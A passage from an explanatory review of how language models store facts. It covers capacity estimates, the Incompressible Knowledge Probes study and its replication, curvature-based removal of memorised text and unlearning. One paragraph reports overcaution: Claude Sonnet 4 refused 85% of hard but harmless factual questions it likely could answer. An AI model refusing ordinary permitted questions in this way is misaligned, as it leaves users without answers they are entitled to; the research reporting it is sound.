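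This suggests that part of what a model learns is a general way to store and retrieve things. To locate it, Nguyen and colleagues took one-layer models that had learned a second set of sequences and forgotten the first, then restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights. These models recalled the first set better than chance. In them, the MLP seems to hold the particular sequences, while attention supplies information in a form that works for both sets. Recall above chance is much weaker evidence than full recall, but the experiment directly tests whether retrieval machinery and stored content can be separated.

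The table below lists these rates and the number of nine-bit facts that a billion parameters could hold at each one. A nine-bit fact has one of 512 equally likely values.

| Source | What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Nine-bit facts per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | About 3.6 | 400 million |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, counting all parameters | 2.04 to 2.19 | 227 to 243 million |
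| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | About 2 | 222 million |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | At least 2.00 | 222 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 appearances per fact | About 1 | 111 million |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to arithmetic questions | About 0.785 | 87 million |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, some sequences much rarer than others | 0.5 to 1 | 56 to 111 million |
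| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 appearances, mixed with unlearnable text | About 0.05 | 6 million |

By comparison, the Wikidata estimate by Lu and colleagues works out to 15 million facts per billion parameters. The rates are hard to compare exactly because the groups counted differently. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, counted a whole sequence as stored once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. But the differences between the rates are too large to come only from counting methods. A single rate, such as 2 bits per parameter, describes a model that has seen every fact many times. Rare facts probably take up more parameters each.

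### Facts a model stores but can't use

A model can also store a fact without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by fine-tuning their models to answer questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, then asking about the other half. When the biographies were worded in many different ways, the models could answer questions about most of what they had memorised. Accuracy was noticeably lower, by a factor of about 1.2, only in models that had stored as much as they could hold.

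Models trained on one biography per person, with fixed wording, stored nearly as many bits per parameter, but the two researchers had found in earlier work that such models could answer almost none of the questions. These models could complete "Anya Briar Forger was born on" in its original context, but fine-tuning didn't teach them to give the date in reply to a question.

One plausible reason is that the model links the date to all the wording before it, not just to the name, so a question without that wording doesn't retrieve the date. Tests that use questions can therefore underestimate how much a model has stored, while tests that measure compression also count facts the model can't use.

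### 1,500 athletes in 250 million weights

The athletes that Google DeepMind's team studied in Pythia 2.8B show how small a set of facts can be compared with the layers that hold it. If the three sports are equally likely, the whole table takes

$$1{,}500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2{,}400 \text{ bits}.$$

The five MLP layers have about 50,000 neurons, or 10,000 each. A standard MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the residual stream has about 2,500 dimensions. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight per dimension, or about 5,000 weights, so the five layers have about 250 million weights in total.

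At 2 bits per parameter, these weights could store 500 million bits, about 200,000 times as many as the sports need. The sports could fit in 1,200 weights, about a quarter of a single neuron's weights.

The gap means that the sports of these athletes account for almost none of what the five layers could store. The same layers process all the other words the model reads, and they may store each athlete's team and birthplace, along with facts about millions of other subjects. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the remaining weights are unused or that they do general computation.

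If the layers use superposition, each sport may be spread across a large share of the 250 million weights and mixed with everything else, so there may be no set of 1,200 weights that holds the sports on its own. The gap between these two numbers helps explain why the lookup was so hard to read, since 2,400 bits of answers reveal very little about how training set 250 million weights.

### Why capacity doesn't show how much of a model holds facts

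These experiments measure capacity by training a model only on facts or random data. An ordinary language model also has to learn grammar, reasoning and much else, and Lu and colleagues found that these use the same limited capacity as facts. When they trained a model on facts together with a language task, such as judging whether a product review was positive, it memorised fewer facts. The facts a model retains also depend on the order of training. A model that had learned 20.9% of a set of company longitudes could recall none of them after it was trained on who wrote which books.

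The web-text experiments by Morris and colleagues can't supply the missing share either, because their definition of memorisation doesn't match what we mean by a stored fact. If a reference model has learned from thousands of pages that Paris is the capital of France, knowing this counts as generalisation, even though it can't be derived from a rule. The fall in memorisation means that models keep fewer details of particular passages, but they could be storing more facts about the world at the same time.

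Estimating the share of a real model that holds facts requires knowing how many facts it has stored, how often each one appeared in training, and how many copies the model keeps. Suppose a model with a billion parameters has stored 20 million nine-bit facts, or 180 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts take up 9% of the model. At 1 bit per parameter they take up 18%, and if the model also stores every fact in reverse, using a similar number of parameters, the share rises to 36%.

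## Testing from outside whether factual knowledge compresses over time

A model can store only a limited number of facts. If every arbitrary fact takes up a fixed number of bits, while better training lets models fit skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, then a new model should reason better than an older one of the same size but store no more facts. Researchers can test this prediction without access to the weights.

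Earlier work had measured trends for both facts and skills. Kandpal and co-authors reported in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, so every tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of percentage points. For general benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues proposed the "densing law" in 2024. They defined a model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Density is effective size divided by actual size, so a model with 3 billion parameters that matches a reference model of 6 billion has a density of 2. The highest density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a new model matches a year-old model about twelve times its size.

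### 1,400 questions about facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested whether the densing law holds for facts. He released the paper in April 2026 and has since revised it. The figures here come from the current version unless otherwise noted.

Li collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 came from Wikidata, 345 are about computer scientists, and Li added the other 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the set. He sorted the questions by testing six "landmark" models of increasing size on them. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and those that none could answer went into the seventh tier. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

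| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | When was the Battle of Hastings? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | What is Peter Druschel's research field? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
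| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | What is Jeffrey Helt's research field? |
| 7 | None | | In which country is Tadekho Hill? |

The test only works if models can't derive the answers. Li used text-matching rules and a language model to remove questions that involve arithmetic on years, alphabetical order or the systematic naming of chemicals, and he checked borderline cases himself. For questions about computer scientists, an answer also has to include a paper, system, institution or co-author, because a model could guess a popular field such as computer architecture. He left out machine-learning researchers because their work appears unusually often in training data.

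These filters remove calculations, but models can still guess. SmolLM2-360M, with 362 million parameters, scored 18% on tier 7, the hardest, compared with 17% for GPT-5. The small model scored only 13% on tier 3, so most of its successes on tier 7 must be lucky guesses or marking errors rather than knowledge of obscure facts. A question about which country a hill is in has few plausible answers, and the name often gives a clue. Li accepts that guesses account for part of the tier 7 scores.

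### Accuracy and model size

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or a refusal scores 0. Naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail scores one half. A model's accuracy $A$ is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The formula predicts 54% for a model with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 52%. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.910$).

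The slope partly reflects how Li built the tiers. The tier 1 landmark should score about one seventh and the tier 5 landmark about five sevenths, because these models defined the tiers. That is a difference of 57 points between two models whose sizes differ by a factor of about 2,000, or 3.3 tenfold steps. The design alone therefore gives about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, and different landmarks would have given a different slope. Models from 19 companies fall close to the same line, which is more informative because almost none of these models were used to define the tiers.

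Li also compared two ways of counting the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active parameters (those a model uses for one token) explained 41%. We would expect this if the facts are spread across all the experts, with different questions drawing on different ones.

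Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, who replicated Li's work, think this comparison exaggerates the difference because active parameter counts mostly fall between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range lowers $R^2$. In the version they examined, estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active parameters.

### A nearly flat trend

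To test for change over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and added the release date to the fit:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2\, t,$$

where $t$ is measured in months. If the densing law applied to facts, with density doubling every 3.5 months, $\beta_2$ would be about +0.0129, or 1.3 points a month. The fitted value was +0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Over the period the models cover, the densing law predicts a gain of about 42 points at a fixed size, and the fitted trend gives about 4.

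Newer models know more on average. Accuracy rises by about one point a month in a fit that leaves out model size, but nearly all of this rise is because newer models tend to be larger.

The interval doesn't rule out slower progress. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.3 points, so a gain of 0.33 points a month, the top of the interval, would let a model match one twice its size released about 13 months earlier. When Li left out the six smallest models, the estimate rose to +0.0020 and came closer to statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). The data therefore show that factual knowledge per parameter grew much more slowly than the densing law predicts, but they don't show that it stayed constant.

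Li made the same calculation for other benchmarks, using scores that companies had published:

| Benchmark | Content | Models | Gain per month at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple-choice exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Facts, from common to very rare | 93 | 0.09 |
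| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

At this rate, a model of a given size gains about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year. Some of the gains on the first three benchmarks could come from training on the questions or similar ones. SimpleQA is the best check on Li's own questions because someone else wrote it, but ten models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

If answers depend on stored facts, extra reasoning shouldn't help much. Li compared 30 models with and without a mode that lets them reason before they answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, helping most on the middle difficulty tiers and making no difference on the hardest. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't recall immediately.

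### The replication

Li also used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. In the April version, this gave about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. After the estimates circulated on Twitter, Sturgeon and Chan reran Li's code and checked his questions. They found two main problems.

The first was in the scoring. To discourage guessing, the April version scored a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0. A small model that answered 10% of a hard tier correctly and the rest wrongly would score −80% on it. The paper stated that negative tier scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. This floor raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line relating accuracy to size. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model. Without the floor, each tenfold increase in size added about 28 points instead of 15.

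The second was in the questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Of these, 86 asked about a researcher who shares a name with at least one other who has 50 or more citations. Most of the others asked about places or institutions with common names. One question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, had an out-of-date answer. Bad questions were concentrated in the hard tiers, which matter most for estimating the largest models.

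With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. The table compares these estimates with those in Li's current version, in trillions of parameters:

| Model | Actual size | Li, April 2026 | Sturgeon and Chan | Li, current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
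| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | 1.7 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

All three methods came within a factor of two of the real size of the DeepSeek models, but they disagree by up to a factor of six on the closed ones. Sturgeon and Chan don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right. Their 90% range for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, and they take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well, with $R^2$ falling from 0.917 to 0.815.

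The time trend stayed flat in every check. The checks included giving each company and each model family its own baseline, removing the reasoning variants, removing the landmark models, and scoring the answers with and without the floor. The time coefficient stayed within 0.004 of zero in all of them, compared with a predicted value of 0.0117 in the April version.

The trend is more robust than the size estimates because Li tested for it by comparing open models whose sizes he knew. To estimate the size of a closed model, he had to invert a logarithm, so on the current line an error of five points in a model's score changes its estimated size by a factor of two. For the largest models, he also had to extend the line beyond nearly all of his data, since few open models in the fit have a trillion parameters or more and the largest has 1.6 trillion.

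Sturgeon and Chan also doubted the densing law. They objected that Xiao and colleagues had calibrated density with very small in-house models and hadn't controlled for obvious alternative explanations, such as developers using more computation to train small models. If so, the law describes a change in training computation as well as in efficiency. The comparison with facts is still informative, because the same extra training did little to improve factual recall.

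### Li's reply and the current version

Li replied that the criticisms of his code and data were fair. He had generated the paper, code, questions and website with his own AI agent and Claude Code in about four days, to test how well the agent could manage such a project. Nobody had reviewed the work before he released it, and he said he had known it was premature.

He also reported estimates for different choices of the penalty, the floor and which open models to include. For GPT-5.5, they ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He had chosen the settings that best fit the open models, and he conceded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

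In the current version, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor is irrelevant. He dropped 89 questions after an automated search for ambiguous names and fitted the line to 93 open models instead of 89. He now describes the estimates for closed models as "effective knowledge capacity" and gives a range for each, such as 1.7 to 17 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro. The time coefficient changed from −0.0010 to +0.0013, and neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

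One appendix of the revision still describes the old penalty of −1 for wrong answers about researchers. Li again used a coding agent to run the experiments and write the paper, directing and reviewing the work by voice. The replication is therefore an important part of the evidence for the flat trend, although it used Li's questions and covered only the April version.

### Other explanations for a flat trend

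We would expect a flat trend if models can't compress arbitrary facts, but it could also occur if developers had not tried to teach their models more rare facts. Companies have strong reasons to improve reasoning and coding, and much weaker reasons to teach a small model the founding dates of obscure towns. One reader of the replication argued that training on ever rarer facts isn't economically worthwhile, and so expected the method to underestimate the sizes of future models.

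Li's own data show how much a model's knowledge depends on its training text. For the most prominent places and institutions in his set, models recalled names 73% of the time but founding years only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but few give the year it opened. If successive models train on similar web text, each fact appears about equally often, and the models may learn a similar set of facts even if they could store more.

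In Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments, models stored about twice as many bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training instead of 100. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by repeating rare facts more often, without finding a new way to compress them. To separate the effect of repetition from that of better compression, researchers could train models of the same size on the same facts, with the same number of repetitions, using old and new training methods. If models trained with the newer methods stored no more facts, that would be much stronger evidence of incompressibility than a comparison of released models.

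Refusals could also hide an increase in knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The newer model refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Li thinks the newer model probably knows at least as much, but he currently scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. If open models have also become more cautious, the newer ones' scores would understate what they know.

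Refusals probably don't explain the whole result, because the trend was also close to zero when Li and his critics penalised wrong answers. A penalty favours models that refuse, so a large shift towards caution should have produced a rising trend. But the penalty has a large effect on the estimates for individual models. In the current version, changing it from 0 to −2 raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters. The fit to open models hardly changes, so it can't be used to determine which penalty is right.

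A model may fail to produce a fact it has stored, even when it tries to answer. *Inside-Out* asked a model each question 1,000 times and separately used the model's internal states to score possible answers. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it. Li asked each question once, so his scores measure the facts that models can express when asked, which may be fewer than the facts they store. This would distort the trend only if the share of stored facts that models fail to express had changed over time.

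Li explains his results by dividing a model's parameters into those for facts, those for skills and those for language. On his account, newer models use the skill and language parameters more efficiently than older ones, but not the fact parameters. But he measured only total size and accuracy, so the division is an assumption. A flat trend could occur whether facts take up 20% of a model or 80%.

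There is also a difficulty with this explanation. If skills now need fewer parameters, the freed parameters could store more facts, and factual scores should rise. Suppose half of a model's parameters hold facts and half hold skills, and better training halves the space that skills need. The room for facts then grows from 50% to 75% of the model, or by a factor of 1.5. On Li's line, this would raise the score by only

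$$0.159 \times \log_{10} 1.5 \approx 0.028,$$

or about 3 points. The small, uncertain gain of about 4 points between 2023 and 2026 would be enough to cover this. The trend is therefore too imprecise to show whether developers freed space for facts, used it for more skills, or never filled their models in the first place. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model with a separate memory for facts, because they then know how many parameters the memory contains.

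## Separating memorised content from general computation in trained weights

Training mixes everything an ordinary language model learns into the same weights. Researchers have tried to split those weights after training and delete the memorised part. If the split were clean, the remaining weights would hold the general machinery, and any ability that survived the deletion would not depend on memorised content.

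Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the most direct attempt at this separation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They sorted the components of a model's weights by how widely the model uses them across inputs, then deleted those it uses for only a few.

### Why rarely used weights look flat

If you change a model's weights slightly in some direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights, the loss may rise steeply or hardly move. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in that direction.

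Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples. A model that recites a passage exactly depends on precise weight values, so a small change breaks the recitation and the loss on that passage jumps. Merullo and his co-authors averaged the curvature over many examples instead, and the relationship reversed. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, write this average as

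$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} F_x ,$$

where $F_x$ describes how sensitive the model's output on example $x$ is to its weights, and $|D|$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 9,999 others. Its average is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. The first is much sharper for the passage it serves but a hundred times flatter overall. Different memorised passages have different sharp directions, so these don't add up, while directions that many passages share do.

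Average curvature reflects how widely the model uses a direction and how much the direction matters when used. It doesn't directly show whether the direction stores a fact.

### Splitting a weight matrix

An exact calculation of curvature needs a grid with one row and one column for every weight. For a matrix of 10 million weights, that grid would have 100 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller grids for each weight matrix $W$:

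$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Here $a$ is the vector that goes into $W$, $g$ describes how the loss changes with the vector that comes out, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a sample of text. The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text similar to the training data through the model, and record $A$ and $G$ for the MLP layers.
2. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each grid. Each direction $v_j$ of $A$ is a pattern in the inputs, with strength $\mu_j$. Each direction $u_i$ of $G$ is a pattern in the outputs to which the loss is sensitive, with strength $\lambda_i$.
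3. Rewrite the weights as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions: $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, with $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$. The curvature of a component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

These steps do not require a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used 500 such passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. They edited three of the model's 32 layers, changing two of the three MLP weight matrices in each.

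They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. Before editing anything, they checked that memorised text activated the flat directions more. At layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to ordinary text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

### How much recitation the edit removed

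Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on training passages that the original model continued word for word for 48 tokens, and on 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens that model could supply. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns to switch off weights so that the loss rises on a given list of passages, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the components that contribute most to the weight matrix and needs no text.

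| | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

The quotations are the more informative test because nobody used them to develop the edits. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, so it seems to have learned to suppress the passages on its list. The other two methods removed most of the quotations, which suggests that much memorised text shares a recognisable position in the weights. SVD did about as well as the curvature edit here, so curvature may not be essential. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion parameters, where 28% of the quotations survived it and 40% survived SVD.

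The edit raised perplexity by a fifth, so it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The edited 7B model still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and recited the opening of the US Constitution, but it could no longer supply the next line of the witches' chant in *Macbeth*.

### From recitation to reasoning

The researchers then ran a wide range of tests on the edited model. This table gives the share of the original score that the model kept for each type of task, with one example:

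| Type of task | Share of score kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% | Training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Arithmetic and maths | 66–74% | GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA, quiz questions | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
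| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The two versions of TriviaQA give the clearest evidence about stored facts. The model lost 13 points when it had to remember the answers but only 4 when it could read them in the prompt. The gain on Boolean expressions is less certain, since it amounts to 12 more correct answers out of 250.

Arithmetic scores fell more than these ranges suggest. The score on a separate test of multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, and the score on counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on computer science exam questions hardly changed.

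Addition follows a rule, so a model doesn't have to memorise sums. The loss of accuracy on addition could mean that the model had memorised them anyway or relied on narrow patterns, or that it had a precise general method that few texts need. Merullo and his co-authors say they can't tell which. A method for exact addition that mattered in one text out of a thousand would look flat on average, just like a memorised passage.

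In a test of 26 relations, the edit barely changed the model's accuracy on countries' largest cities but reduced its accuracy on company chief executives by 78%. The researchers think this is because facts about countries appear more often in training text, although they ordered the relations using data from a different model. If they are right, some stored facts survive the edit because many texts use them. The edit would then separate common from rare content, which only partly matches the distinction between retrieval machinery and stored facts.

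Bernstein and colleagues analysed this problem in a simple linear model. Its inputs contain useful features and "barcode" features, random numbers that happen to identify each example and so let the model memorise errors in its training labels. Deleting the barcode features improves predictions on new examples. But a method that has to find them from the data can't distinguish them from a useful feature whose variance is below

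$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}},$$

where $d$ is the number of barcode features, each with a variance of 1, $n$ is the number of examples and $r$ is the number of useful features. With $d = 100$ and $n - r = 400$, a useful feature needs a variance above 1.5 to stand out. Deleting flat directions therefore also deletes weak but general features.

### Memorised answers that contradict a rule

The curvature results suggest that memorised content is stored partly in its own weights. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that memorised content can also depend on a model's general machinery. They trained small transformers on two tasks with exact rules and gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers, which the models could only memorise.

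One task was to add two four-digit numbers. The other was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which the model could answer by combining two facts from its training data, that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen.

Both models learned the rule first. After about 4,000 training steps, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it started to give the memorised answers instead.

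The model seems to work out the correct answer and then overwrite it with the memorised one. Du and colleagues converted the model's internal vectors into token scores after each layer. After the third of four layers, the top-scoring digit was the correct one for about half of these sums and the memorised one for about 10%. After the last layer, it was the memorised one almost every time.

In the two-step task, the researchers erased the intermediate person, Drew in the example, from the model's internal vectors. This made the memorised answers less likely, though the effect was smaller than on questions that the model answered by reasoning. A model that had simply stored a wrong answer for the whole question wouldn't need to identify Adam's mentor. The circuit for the questions answered by reasoning used about 19% of the model's connections, and 95% of these also belonged to the circuit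 for memorised answers.

In the addition model, memorisation worked through small changes to existing neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorised 6108 instead of the correct 7564 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, the neuron mostly kept this pattern, but its activity for that sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic.

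They also disabled the most important attention heads, which usually hurt memorised answers less than correct ones. They took this as evidence against a lookup, reasoning that a lookup should fail if part of its key is missing. That is true of a table that needs an exact match, but a Hebbian memory can lose part of a key and still rank the right value first. The result therefore doesn't rule out a lookup spread over many weights.

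### Do the two results conflict?

The two results are mostly compatible, because memorised wrong answers seem to rely on the general mechanism but not the other way round. Du and colleagues showed this by replacing the activity of MLP layers in the finished addition model with their activity from before it had memorised the wrong answers. Memorisation collapsed, but the model still solved new sums. Deleting memorised answers can therefore leave the general mechanism intact, although deleting the mechanism would also damage the memorised answers.

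If a network still computes the right answer for an example whose wrong answer it has memorised, removing the memorised answer should reveal the right one. Goodfire's experiments on image classifiers fit this account. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. After their edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%, although its training data had never paired those images with their true labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a classifier trained without wrong labels.

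If an edit removes a memorised wrong sum, the model can still compute the correct one, but if it removes an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, the model can only guess. Some of the "general" mechanism in the two-step task is also fact recall, since the model has to look up who mentors Adam. The experiment shows how a model stores exceptions on top of facts it already knows, but not how it stores the facts themselves.

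### Where memorised text sits

Researchers disagree about which parts of a network hold memorised text. Studies have pointed to MLP layers, attention heads and the vectors for input words, and some have questioned whether localisation methods work at all. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* suggests that memorised content lies along flat directions, though it may have no fixed place among the layers. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image generators, where flat directions correspond mainly to memorisation.

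Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how much each parameter of the Pythia models had helped to reduce the loss on memorised passages, then set the most influential ones to zero. In the model with 1 billion parameters, zeroing well under a thousandth of them stopped nearly all recitation of these passages, while the loss on other passages changed by less than 0.1. In models up to this size, disabling a single attention head could have the same effect.

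This cut is much smaller than Goodfire's, but the evidence is narrower. The researchers tested it on the same 64 passages they had used to choose the parameters, so it may not remove other memorised text. They checked for damage mainly through the loss on 64 control passages, and say the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

Their analysis of training may help explain why memorised passages end up in flat directions. Passages the model had memorised after seeing them at most five times lay in directions that updates from other text barely affected. Such directions would also look flat on average. Passages that appeared more often lay in directions that other updates kept overwriting, and they probably survived because repetition restored them. The sample included only passages the model still recited at the end of training, so it doesn't show that rare text is generally safe from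 overwriting.

Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation was strongest in the lower layers, whereas Dentan and colleagues had pointed to the final layers for recalled passages in the same family of models. Merullo and colleagues got their best results in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, but in the first and last layers of their image classifier. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in method, since the layers where training stores a memory are not necessarily the ones that matter most when the model recites it.

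Bernstein and colleagues extended the curvature work by calculating exact curvature for each layer of small networks. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only 45 directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated the photographs from the noise images.

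They also trained a small transformer to infer a rule from examples in its prompt. It learned to do this for new rules, then lost some of that ability as it memorised the rules in its training set. Deleting flat directions from the middle MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, while doing the same to the attention layer made everything worse. This fits the division between MLP and attention layers that Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of in their one-layer models.

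Memorised content may also show up in a model's activations rather than its weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identified linear features in the residual stream that control the balance between reasoning and recall. A model could have such features without storing reasoning and recall in separate weights.

### How a failed separation shows

A failed separation can damage abilities that shouldn't depend on memorised content, and perplexity alone is a poor test for such damage. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that one way of choosing which weights to delete destroyed accuracy on reasoning problems while barely changing perplexity. The study also found that the weights important for reasoning couldn't be separated from those important in general. A useful check therefore tests arithmetic, rare facts and reasoning separately.

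Average scores can also hide damage to rare content. *CurvDelta* (2026) limits new learning and unlearning to flat directions so that changes don't disturb what a model already does. If those directions hold rare facts, the changes could overwrite them without much effect on the average loss.

Facts that seem deleted may also be recoverable. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) evaluated several unlearning methods by retraining the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then testing it on others that couldn't be inferred from them. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy whenever the method had preserved the model's other abilities. Retraining couldn't have taught the model the facts it was tested on, so they must still have been in the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for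 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that just emphasising keywords in a prompt can recover much of the forgotten knowledge, and that methods which prevent this tend to damage the model much more widely.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely, and expect that some would return after further training. When they shifted the position of the prompt, the edited model matched about 13 tokens of the original passage on average, up from 7. They didn't report a retraining test, such as retraining the edited model on half the company chief executives and asking about the other half. If accuracy on the second half stayed low, the edit probably removed the facts. If accuracy recovered, the edit had only blocked access to them.

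The result can also depend on which data researchers use to measure curvature. Bernstein and colleagues trained a classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its images. The sharpest directions across the network captured the real task when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but this separation broke down when they included the mislabelled ones, although it survived in some layers. Mislabelled images look like correctly labelled ones, so they presumably activate the same directions, whereas random noise doesn't.

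This makes the method harder to apply without labels, since choosing clean data requires knowing which examples the model has memorised. For a language model, it is unclear what would count as clean data, because the sentences that teach it grammar also state facts. In Goodfire's image classifiers, the separation generally became sharper with stronger weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small.

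## Moving facts into a separate memory during training

Researchers can give a model a separate memory while it trains, instead of removing memorised content from its weights afterward. If a small network with such a memory recalls as many facts as a much larger ordinary one, most of those facts don't need to be stored in the same weights as everything else.

### Memory layers

In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) added a searchable memory of up to a billion parameters to a transformer. A 12-layer model with this memory outperformed an ordinary 24-layer model and ran twice as fast.

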